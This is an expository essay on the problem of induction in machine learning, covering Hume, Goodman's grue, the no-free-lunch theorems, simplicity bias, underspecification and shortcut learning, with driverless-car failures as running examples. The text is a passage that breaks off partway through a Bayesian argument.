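# The problem of induction in learned systems: what finite data can show about rare cases

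## From observed cases to unseen ones

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. People make such inferences constantly, for example from the bread they have eaten to the next loaf, or from a sample of voters to the electorate. Unlike a valid deduction, an inductive inference can have true premises and a false conclusion. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and restated it more briefly in 1748. The problem now also arises in engineering, because many machines are learned systems, which get most of their behaviour from a procedure that fits adjustable parameters to examples. The examples are finite, and the system has to work in situations they did not include.

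Suppose a company's driverless cars have come up behind a million stopped vehicles and braked for or steered round every one. Now one of the cars approaches a stopped low-loader with a wind-turbine blade sticking out several metres behind it at windscreen height. Nothing like it appears in the recordings used to build the system or in anything the fleet has encountered since. What do the million successes give anyone reason to expect?

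The natural answer, that the car will very probably stop because the cars always have, assumes that the low-loader resembles the earlier vehicles in whatever respects matter for stopping. Nothing in the record establishes this. The general premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the respects that matter, is called the uniformity assumption, and Hume's argument concerns what could support it.

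### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume divides everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, are true whatever the world contains, and denying one leads to a contradiction. A matter of fact can be denied without contradiction, even one as hard to doubt as that the sun will rise tomorrow. So logic alone cannot explain why people believe facts they can neither see nor remember. Hume's answer is that they rely on cause and effect, as a man does who finds a watch on a desert island and concludes that someone was once there. Knowledge of causes comes in turn from experience. A person who had never seen one billiard ball strike another could not work out, by inspecting the first, that the second would move. As far as that person could tell, the first might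 bounce straight back, or both might stop.

Hume then asks what supports conclusions from experience, using bread as his example. Past loaves nourished the people who ate them, but strictly, this is information only about those loaves at those times. The eater sees the bread's colour and texture but not the property that makes it nourishing, so a new loaf might look the same and lack that property. He asks what reasoning leads from "such objects have always had this effect" to "similar objects will have this effect". That reasoning would need the uniformity assumption as a premise.

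Hume finds only two kinds of reasoning that could establish the premise that unobserved cases will be like observed ones. Demonstrative reasoning proves a claim by showing that its denial is contradictory, but denying this premise involves no contradiction. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Reasoning from experience would be circular, because every argument from experience already assumes the premise. However regular the past has been, that alone "proves not, that, for the future, it will continue so".

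The circularity is easy to miss in practice. An engineer worried about the low-loader might point out that the fleet has coped each time it met a new kind of vehicle, such as its first tractor or its first street sweeper. This is better evidence than the raw count of a million because it concerns unfamiliar cases. But the engineer is still reasoning from past unfamiliar cases to the next one, which assumes that the next one will be no stranger, in the respects that matter, than the others were.

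The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument in eight premises, several of which philosophers have contested. Some doubt that all inductive inferences rest on one principle of uniformity. But Hume's dilemma also applies to a single inference without that principle. The next loaf of bread could be poisonous without contradiction, and an appeal to past loaves still seems circular, though the circularity takes more care to state. Others look for a demonstrative argument that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, which the conceivability of a poisonous loaf does not rule out. Still others reject the premise that an inference with no chain of reasoning behind it has no justification. Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as a cognitive psychologist, describing how people reach such conclusions without judging whether they are entitled to them.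 Some philosophers accept the sceptical result, and Karl Popper denied that science needs induction at all.

Hume thought people generalise out of custom, or habit. After seeing flame and heat together many times, a person who sees flame expects heat, and a child who has touched a candle avoids candles without constructing any argument. Hume also makes a point that applies directly to driving records. Nobody trusts one trial as much as a hundred like it, yet if reason drew the conclusion from the instances, one should be enough, because the other ninety-nine are no different. A statistician can reply that a hundred trials exclude flukes that one trial leaves open. This is a good reply, but it relies on a premise about how the trials and the future cases came about, which is a more exact form of the uniformity assumption.

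### Justification and fallibility

The claim that induction sometimes goes wrong is different from the claim that it lacks justification. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain expects a dry day one time in ten, so a dry day does not show that the forecast was unreasonable. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1984) says more generally that a valid inductive argument may lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Hume's challenge is to ask what entitles the forecaster to derive any figure for tomorrow, including the 90 per cent, from the records of other days, and a long run of successful forecasts would not answer that question.

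Both issues come up with real systems. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, identified a software fault that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates. A year later, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

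Anyone who inferred from the update that the problem was over drew a false conclusion. Whether it was also an unreasonable one is a separate matter, and a count of violations cannot settle it. That depends on what tests Waymo had run, how closely they resembled the streets around Austin's schools, and how many buses the cars had treated correctly. (The claim to do better than human drivers is even compatible with some violations, since human drivers pass stopped school buses too.)

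### Goodman's new riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman added a second problem to Hume's. Even if we assume that the future will resemble the past, it is unclear which predictions follow, because past cases can resemble future ones in countless respects, and different respects lead to conflicting predictions.

Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper conducts electricity. A man in a room who is a third son gives no support to the claim that every man in the room is a third son. The two inferences have the same form, so the form cannot explain the difference. Goodman's best-known example makes the difficulty sharper. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives, one fixes a future time *t* and defines a new word:

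An object is **grue** if and only if it is examined before time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, since the two words apply to the same things among those examined before *t*. The evidence that all emeralds are green is therefore also evidence that all emeralds are grue. But the hypotheses differ about an emerald first examined after *t*, which will be green under the first and blue under the second. No stone has to change colour at *t*. Goodman himself corrected the common misunderstanding that grue emeralds must do so, in a passage that the mathematician Timothy Chow reproduces. If all emeralds were grue, the green ones would be those that people examined before *t*. Anyone can define endlessly many more predicates of this sort that fit every emerald examined so far.

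Rudolf Carnap defended restricting induction to purely qualitative predicates, which would exclude "grue" because its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a time. Goodman replied with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not so examined and green. A speaker raised on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", and could object that this definition mentions a time. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so nothing in their grammar or meaning favours either one. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment: "green" overrides "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. This is a plausible description of human practice, but it gives no independent reason to think that unexamined emeralds will be green, as that practice predicts.

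The riddle is harder to dismiss for a learned system than for emeralds, which nobody seriously expects to be blue. The driving software might brake for every stopped vehicle, or only for those whose rear ends look like something in its training examples. A million successes fit both descriptions equally well, but the two give different predictions for the low-loader, and the second, odder description could easily be the true one. Entrenchment is not much help, because although "stopped vehicle" is entrenched in human speech, the label a person attached to each example does not determine which features of the image the fitted parameters respond to. Ratti concludes more generally, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, that machine learning has to start from the uniformity of nature, and that a learner needs further assumptions to narrow down the ways in which past and future might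 be alike.

### How a learned driving system is made

In a common design for self-driving cars, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) record the surroundings many times a second. Neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters, convert these recordings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and categories such as "cyclist" or "lorry". Other networks predict where each object will go next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, using a stored map of lanes, signs and signals. Hand-written rules constrain its choice, such as a rule to stay put while a school bus has its stop arm out. Some developers replace most of this chain with a single large network that converts sensor readings into a driving path.

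The networks get their parameters from training data, which consist of recorded scenes, often with labels attached by people or other software. A training program runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output is from the labels, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Ratti classes most learning of this sort as enumerative induction, the pattern "all observed As have been B, so the next A will be B", with the fitted network in place of the general statement. Engineers hold back a separate set of examples, the test data, and count the network's errors on them after training. This can expose a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that fails on kinds of scene missing from both sets, which is a serious limitation when both come from the same cars in the same cities.

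The hand-written rules escape some of these worries, since nobody fitted them to examples, but a rule about school buses has no effect until another part of the system reports a school bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. On this account, the car went ahead because of a human mistake, although the software had not answered the question itself. The record of a driving system therefore reflects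 its sensors, networks, rules and people together, and it takes further work to find out which of them were responsible for a given success or failure.

A distribution assigns a probability to each kind of case, such as a 3 per cent chance that a stopped vehicle on a car's routes is a bus. The training distribution describes the process that produced the training examples, such as certain cars driving on certain streets in certain months. Under i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling, each case is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, like drawing a ball from an urn, then putting it back and shaking the urn before the next draw. If test cases and future cases are both drawn this way from the same distribution, the error on a large test set is a good estimate of the average error on future cases.

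Driving data are only roughly independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Successive moments of one journey are nearly identical, so they are not independent, and the distribution shifts as roadworks, seasons and vehicle designs change. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) argues that people base assumptions such as independence on earlier observations, which are themselves fallible. Hume's circularity therefore returns in the i.i.d. assumption, because mathematics can prove what follows from i.i.d. sampling, but the belief that the roads supply i.i.d. samples is itself a conclusion from experience.

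A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure, such as collisions per million miles. For a driving system, it means little without an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is permitted to run. Waymo calls its system "Level 4", a grade from the engineering body SAE International for vehicles that drive with no human ready to take over, but only within set areas or conditions. The Straits Times reported that Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States in November 2026, after California had barred its cars from freeways because several had entered active construction zones. Shrinking the operating domain in this way removes a class of hazards without improving how the software handles them.

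### Three questions about performance

A person who asks how well such a system performs may have in mind its average performance on cases like the training data, its performance on rare cases within the training distribution, or its performance on cases outside that distribution. A small formula keeps these apart. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an encounter is of kind *i*, and *e*ᵢ the probability that the system fails in an encounter of that kind. The overall probability of failure per encounter is

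*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

**Average performance** is this whole sum, computed with the probabilities of the training distribution. Engineers can estimate it without knowing any of the separate terms if the test set is large and the sampling is close to i.i.d.

**Performance on a rare case** is a single *e*ᵢ whose *p*ᵢ is small, so it can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose overhanging loads make up one in 100,000 stopped vehicles, and the system fails on every one of them and on nothing else. Its overall failure probability is then one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 encounters, drawn i.i.d., has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no overhanging load, in which case the system gets a perfect score.

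**Performance outside the distribution** is how well the system handles kinds of case that have zero probability under the training distribution. Their terms in the sum are zero whatever the value of *e*ᵢ, so even knowing the average exactly would set no limit on how badly the system handles them. They begin to matter when the company moves into a new city or when something new appears on the streets of the old one. They can also occur within the operating domain. For example, a low-loader on a permitted street in clear weather is inside the domain but may be outside the training distribution.

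A rare case is often hard to tell from one outside the distribution. In a rolling roadblock, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind. The motoring journalist Mack Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a Waymo car in California came up behind one and tried to drive past, and he treats this as a failure to interpret a novel situation. The situation may have been novel to the system, but people who drive on Californian freeways for long enough do run into rolling roadblocks, so the company's recordings may well include a few. An outsider cannot tell from the incident whether they do. The low-loader raises the same difficulty. Its absence from a million encounters is compatible with a probability of zero or one too small to show up. More driving on the same roads will eventually supply examples unless the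 probability is zero.

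## Why the same training data fit many different rules

A million safe encounters with stopped vehicles fitted two descriptions of the driving software, one in which it would brake for the low-loader and one in which it might not. Far more than two descriptions fit. For any finite set of labelled examples, we can count the rules that agree with all of them but disagree with each other on other cases. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results based on this kind of counting. Some computer scientists rank them among the most important results about statistical learning, and some philosophers read them as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism.

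### A case with eight inputs

Suppose a learner has to decide whether a car must avoid an object on the road. It knows only whether the object is tall or flat, moving or still, and dark or pale. That makes eight kinds of object, and the correct label for each is either yes (avoid it) or no (drive over it). The training examples cover all four flat kinds, labeled no, and the tall, still, pale kind, labeled yes. The other three tall kinds do not appear.

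A rule here assigns a label to each of the eight kinds. Each of the three unseen kinds could have either label, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the training examples perfectly. The table lists these rules, with the scores of two learners on the unseen kinds. The first learner answers yes to all three, and the second answers yes only to the moving, pale one.

| Tall, still, dark | Tall, moving, pale | Tall, moving, dark | First learner's correct answers | Second learner's correct answers |
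|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 2 |

Both columns add up to 12, an average of 1.5 correct answers out of 3 across the eight rules. Any other set of guesses gives the same average, because it gets all three right under one rule, two right under three rules, one right under three and none right under one. However the learner analysed the five examples, it had to end up with one of these eight sets of guesses, so it would do no better on average than tossing a coin for each unseen kind.

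*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. For any unseen input, the same number of these rules assign each label. In the example, four of the eight rules label the tall, still, dark object "yes" and four label it "no". Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 kinds of object, so a training set with a million different kinds would leave 48,576 unseen. The number of rules that fit would have more than 14,000 digits.

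### What the theorems average over

The figure of 1.5 is an average over rules, each weighted equally, not over days of driving or the training sets a company might have collected. Wolpert's general version also weights all rules equally. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he states that, summed over all possible target rules, the distribution of a learner's errors does not depend on which learning algorithm it uses. This holds for a broad range of ways of scoring errors, provided that the score counts only inputs missing from the training set.

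Learning theory normally scores a learner on fresh draws from the distribution, which may repeat examples from the training set. Wolpert's measure excludes these repeats to separate generalising from recall. The choice of measure matters for rare cases because a driving system can score very well on the usual one when nearly every new encounter is of a familiar kind. Wolpert does not claim that either measure is the right one.

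The result is stronger than Hume's in one respect. Hume's examples, such as something that looks like snow but burns like fire, involve a regularity that might stop holding. In the road-debris case, one fixed rule governs all eight kinds, the labels contain no mistakes, and the rule will be the same tomorrow. Even a learner that assumes all this has, on average, no better than an even chance of labeling an unseen kind correctly, because the rule could be equally stable whether tall, dark objects are harmless or not.

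The no-free-lunch theorems are weaker than Hume's argument in another respect. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the theorems match only the first half of Hume's dilemma, about what logic can prove, so a sceptical conclusion still needs his circularity argument.

### The dispute over equal weights

Critics replied to Wolpert almost at once that giving every rule equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely whatever the learner has seen, the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones. George Boole noticed the same thing about drawing balls from a bag in 1854. If each ball has an equal chance of being black or white, drawing some of them gives no guidance about later draws.

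Wolpert answers that the real world's departure from equal weights helps only someone who can say in which direction it departs. He also argues that the algorithms still perform equally when averaged over all possible weightings. He adds that the theorems are a tool for comparing algorithms and do not assume that the world really is random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all weightings equal weight needs as much justification as giving all rules equal weight. In their view, Wolpert must provide that justification because he claims that all algorithms are equivalent, and he has not done so.

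They seem right about the equivalence claim, but Wolpert's first answer still holds. To prefer one algorithm, a person has to believe something specific about which rules are likely.

A more modest theorem needs no weights. For every learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the table's last row, the learner that always answers yes gets nothing right, while one that always answers no would get everything right. The problem remains even if we consider only orderly worlds, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1963) showed. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of his argument. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by running the program and, at each step, writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting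 string is completely regular, in the sense that a program generates it. Some other program therefore predicts it perfectly, but the first program never learns it.

Every learner therefore has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here. A learner with no bias could only reproduce its training examples.

### Justification relative to a model

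Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every data-only learner has a bias but argue that some standard algorithms can still be justified. Many standard algorithms take a model as well as data, and the model carries the bias. In empirical risk minimisation, one of the most common methods, the user supplies a class of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

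In the road debris example, the same algorithm can make opposite predictions from the same five examples, depending on which class of rules the user supplies. Suppose the class contains eight rules, made up of the six that decide the label from a single feature, plus "always yes" and "always no". Only "avoid tall objects" fits all five examples, so the algorithm answers yes for all three unseen kinds of object. Suppose instead that the class contains the eight rules that each say to avoid exactly one kind of object. Only "avoid tall, still, pale objects" fits, so the algorithm answers no for all three.

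Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning algorithm can be justified relative to the class of rules it chooses from. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the fewest training errors. Generalisation bounds show that if the examples are i.i.d. and the class is not too large for the sample, this rule comes close to the best in the class, whatever class the user chose. An algorithm that picked the rule with the *most* training errors would come close to the worst. So there is a mathematical reason to prefer the first algorithm, and Wolpert's claim that neither has more inherent justification looks odd.

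Wolpert defends the claim by comparing two ways of choosing between learners. Cross-validation tests them on held-back examples and keeps the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. He shows that for some weightings of the possible worlds, anti-cross-validation does better than a coin toss on unseen inputs and cross-validation does worse than one. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits how far cross-validation can fall behind the best available learner on average over new draws. In some worlds, anti-cross-validation can still do better on the inputs not yet seen, and cross-validation can still fail completely on a kind of case that makes up one draw in 100,000.

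A model-relative justification does not justify the model itself. A user with good reason to think that one feature decides whether an object is dangerous has good reason to trust the first set of answers, but that reason must come from outside the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the question of what justifies the model goes beyond machine learning and returns to the original problem of induction.

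Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, doesn't start from a short list of candidate rules. Some image networks are flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels, so the class of rules they can represent excludes very little. A network's bias toward some rules comes from its architecture, starting parameters and training procedure, which together make those rules easier to reach than others. It is difficult to judge whether this bias is reasonable because nobody has written it down.

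### Local facts and the regress

It may be a mistake to look for one justification that covers all inductions. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume wrongly inferred "there is some assumption that every induction needs" from "every induction needs some assumption". John Norton goes further in his material theory of induction. He argues that no formal scheme justifies inductions, and that each one is justified by a fact about its particular subject.

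The theory handles Goodman's contrast between copper and third sons well, because samples of a metal tend to share their electrical properties, while no similar fact connects the birth order of the men in a room. In the low-loader's case, a relevant local fact might be that a lidar pulse reflects from a solid surface regardless of the kind of vehicle. This would support some confidence that the sensor will register the blade, even though no blade has ever been in front of it.

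One objection is that this leads to a regress, since the fact about lidar rests on earlier inductions, which rest on other facts, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who discuss Norton together with similar proposals, doubt that he escapes the regress. Samir Okasha, who also defends a local view, finds a regress less troubling than a single untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this does not settle the matter, but they agree that local assumptions are closer to what people argue about in real enquiries.

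The local view has a clear advantage for engineering because people can test a claim about reflected laser light in a laboratory, without waiting to encounter a turbine blade. But a local fact supports a prediction about a learned system only if the system's behaviour depends on that fact. Even if the laser pulse reflects as expected, the network may discard the reflection because nothing like it belonged to a vehicle in the training data.

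### Following the best record so far

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz asks whether some method can be shown to predict nearly as well as whichever method turns out best, even if no method can be shown to succeed. His candidate is meta-induction, which combines the predictions of rival methods, giving more weight to those that have done well. Ordinary induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction currently supports using it.

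The mathematics behind this is sound and needs no assumption about the world. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* sets out a version in which the forecaster averages its predictors' probabilities, with weights that change according to the predictors' success. The loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The forecaster's total loss never exceeds that of predictor *i* by more than −log *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is that predictor's starting weight. With 16 predictors of equal starting weight and logarithms to base 2, the excess is at most 4 bits for every possible sequence of events and any number of rounds.

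Wolpert accepts such results but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences, the error on the next digit is still one half, however the forecaster combines its predictors. The results guarantee that the forecaster is never far behind its rivals when they are compared on the same sequence. The no-free-lunch theorems allow head-to-head advantages of this kind, but on the usual Bayesian account of decisions, these advantages give no reason to choose one algorithm over another. Wolpert also notes that scientists compare only a few theories and seldom revise their choice after each observation, which weakens the guarantee as a defence of actual science.

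A guarantee of staying close to the best available method gives someone who must bet anyway some reason to use the forecaster, but it doesn't show that the bet is safe, because every predictor in the pool may be wrong. The guarantee is also a poor fit for rare hazards because it limits only the total excess over all rounds. The forecaster can incur all 4 bits of excess in a single round, by giving an event one-sixteenth of the probability that the best predictor gave it, and the guarantee still holds even if that round is the one with the turbine blade.

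### A preference for simplicity

Most people shown the five examples of road debris would say "avoid tall objects", and would defend that rule as simpler than the alternatives. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that this preference for simplicity explains why machine learning works despite the no-free-lunch theorems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, but nearly all strings of that length have high complexity, because there are far too few short programs to produce them. The theorems weight all labellings equally, so they put almost all the weight on patternless ones.

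Real datasets are strongly patterned. Researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and data tables to well below the length that random labels would need. Neural networks also tend to learn the same simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. In one experiment, the researchers turned table rows, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images with one pixel per entry and gave them to networks built for photographs. The networks still classified them well, although neighbouring pixels had no spatial relation to one another.

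A further experiment tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For example, the expression (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest expression for it grew longer. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text, so the researchers also tested the smaller GPT-2 architecture with random, untrained parameters. It also produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance would. This is good evidence that part of the bias comes from the architecture.

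*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that people once took the no free lunch theorems as a reason to build a specialised learner for each problem, but that deep learning has succeeded with general-purpose learners. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models.

Their argument is itself inductive, because it draws a conclusion about the next dataset from the compressibility of datasets people have already collected. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting applies to whole problems. If a learner has seen the complete solutions to many problems, every possible solution to the next problem is still consistent with that record, and all are equally supported unless the learner already had a bias about how problems resemble one another. They apply this to evolution with a simple model, in which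 each creature in a vast population is born with a fixed random rule for answering questions and a wrong answer is fatal. After three days, every survivor has answered three questions correctly. On the fourth day, the survivors do no better than chance, unless some rules were more common than others in the first generation. So a long history of success, including our own as a species, can refine a bias but cannot be its original source.

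Inductive evidence is appropriate for Goldblum and colleagues' purpose, which is to show that the theorems' equal weighting is a bad description of the problems people actually have. Their argument would fail only as an answer to Hume.

Simplicity is also hard to define. Ebtekar and colleagues use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, in which counting starts again at 0 after 18. A function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits these observations and takes 0 to 0. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits them, but takes 0 to 9. The size of the family each rule belongs to gives no reason to prefer the first, since there are 361 straight-line rules and the second rule also belongs to a family of 361. The second family seems contrived, but that impression is the same preference that needs to be justified. In general, a suitable choice of description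 language can make almost any favoured rule shorter to state than its rivals, just as a speaker raised on "grue" would find "green" the more complicated word.

Attempts to justify a preference for simple rules continue. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) derives a qualified justification from the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. The guarantee is roughly that low error on the training examples is a more reliable sign of low error on new ones when the class of candidate rules is small. A sequel (Sterkenburg, 2026) extends the argument to regularisation, the common practice of accepting a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule. Ebtekar and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that a small class protects against being misled by the sample, but learning theory does not determine *which* small class contains a good rule.

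Their proposal replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning that a learner should favour rules that are short to state given the information it already has. They prove that an idealised learner of this kind does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's program already contained information about the answers. This ideal learner is impossible to compute, so the theorem provides a standard of comparison rather than a method for building one. What counts as accessible also depends entirely on the prior information, which for a driving system is whatever its developers and earlier training happened to put in.

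Even if all these difficulties were solved and real data did favour simple rules, rare cases would still be a weak point, because exceptions make a rule longer. Suppose a learner minimises the sum of its training errors and a complexity penalty, and a special provision for overhanging loads adds as much to the total as 20 errors. If the training data contain 500 overhanging loads, including the provision lowers the total, but if they contain only 3, the learner gets a lower total by leaving it out and misjudging all 3. A preference for simplicity therefore helps with rare cases that follow the common pattern and does harm with those that are exceptions to it. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between whole problems on which a learner generalises badly and unusual inputs on which a generally successful model fails, and their evidence concerns whole problems.

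### Equal test scores, different networks

The rival rules so far have been hypothetical, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) produced real ones in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They use "underspecification" to mean that training and test data are not enough to distinguish between models that behave differently on other inputs. To look for it, they trained the same network many times on the same data and changed only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They checked that the resulting networks scored nearly equally on ordinary test images, then gave them stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

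One group was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. A second was 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. These all started from the same version, already trained on 300 million images, and differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with the most severe level of artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

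| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The large drops in accuracy are mainly evidence of distribution shift, which affects all the networks. The evidence of underspecification is the spread between copies of the same network, shown in brackets. For ResNet-50, this spread was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average would score about 22 per cent on pixelated images, and a copy one standard deviation below would score about 17 per cent, though nobody could have predicted which would do better from their scores on ordinary images. Across the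 damaged-image tests, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a network's ordinary score and its score under stress. The larger network was much more accurate, but its copies also diverged.

Models with similar average accuracy can still disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy, yet two of them gave different answers to 51 per cent of the images, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. For BiT, the figures were 25 and 9 per cent. Some of this disagreement is due to low accuracy, since two wrong answers can differ. Even so, the choice of seed, which no engineer would regard as a decision about how the system should behave, changed the answer to a large share of unusual pictures.

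The researchers found the same pattern in medical networks. They tested ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and this difference was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied noticeably between copies for some skin types, but only one of the four groups examined showed more variation than chance would easily explain, and the researchers called that result exploratory.

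These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and none of them drove a car. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks, which include ResNet-50 and BiT. The percentages are therefore not estimates for a current driving system. But the mechanism does not depend on a particular design, because a test on i.i.d. examples cannot distinguish two rules that agree on almost everything the test is likely to contain, whatever the network's size or score.

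The experiments may understate the problem, because networks that differ only in their seed still share their architecture, training data and objective. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary test images, whereas two networks with that accuracy and independent errors would have disagreed on at least 37 per cent. The copies therefore tended to fail on the same images. Some images are just hard or badly labelled, but part of the overlap may come from tendencies the networks share, which retraining with a new seed would not reveal. This limits the popular safeguard of running several copies of a network and treating disagreement as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that such groups are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but agreement among the copies is weaker evidence that they are right, since all of them may rely on the same misleading feature.

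### Shortcuts

Researchers knew about misleading features before 2020. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they already judged suspicious, so the ink was a good predictor of the label in the training pictures. The ink would be absent if the network were used as intended, to examine patients before a doctor did. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called the general pattern "shortcut learning", in which a network does well on ordinary tests by using a feature that doesn't track what its designers intended.

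D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can come to rely on a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut improves test scores. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, some of which was not visible in the skin itself, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on test pictures from the same source. Any procedure that rewards test scores will therefore tend to find the shortcut, whatever the seed. In the second, the problem is underspecified, meaning that a sound rule scores just as well as the shortcut and the training procedure doesn't favour either. Retraining with different seeds can expose the second kind of failure but is little help with the first, because all the copies will use the ink.

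A driving system could have either problem with the low-loader. Braking only for familiar-looking rear ends would be a shortcut, perhaps based on number plates and red lights at about waist height. On recordings of ordinary traffic, this shortcut would score about as well as braking for any solid object. It might even score better if the recordings also contained many harmless things that look solid, such as clouds of steam or plastic bags.

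### What the data leave open about rare cases

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much the million encounters contribute. Let rule A be "brake for any solid object in the path" and rule B "brake for any object whose rear looks like those in the training data". An engineer wants to know which rule describes the software. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

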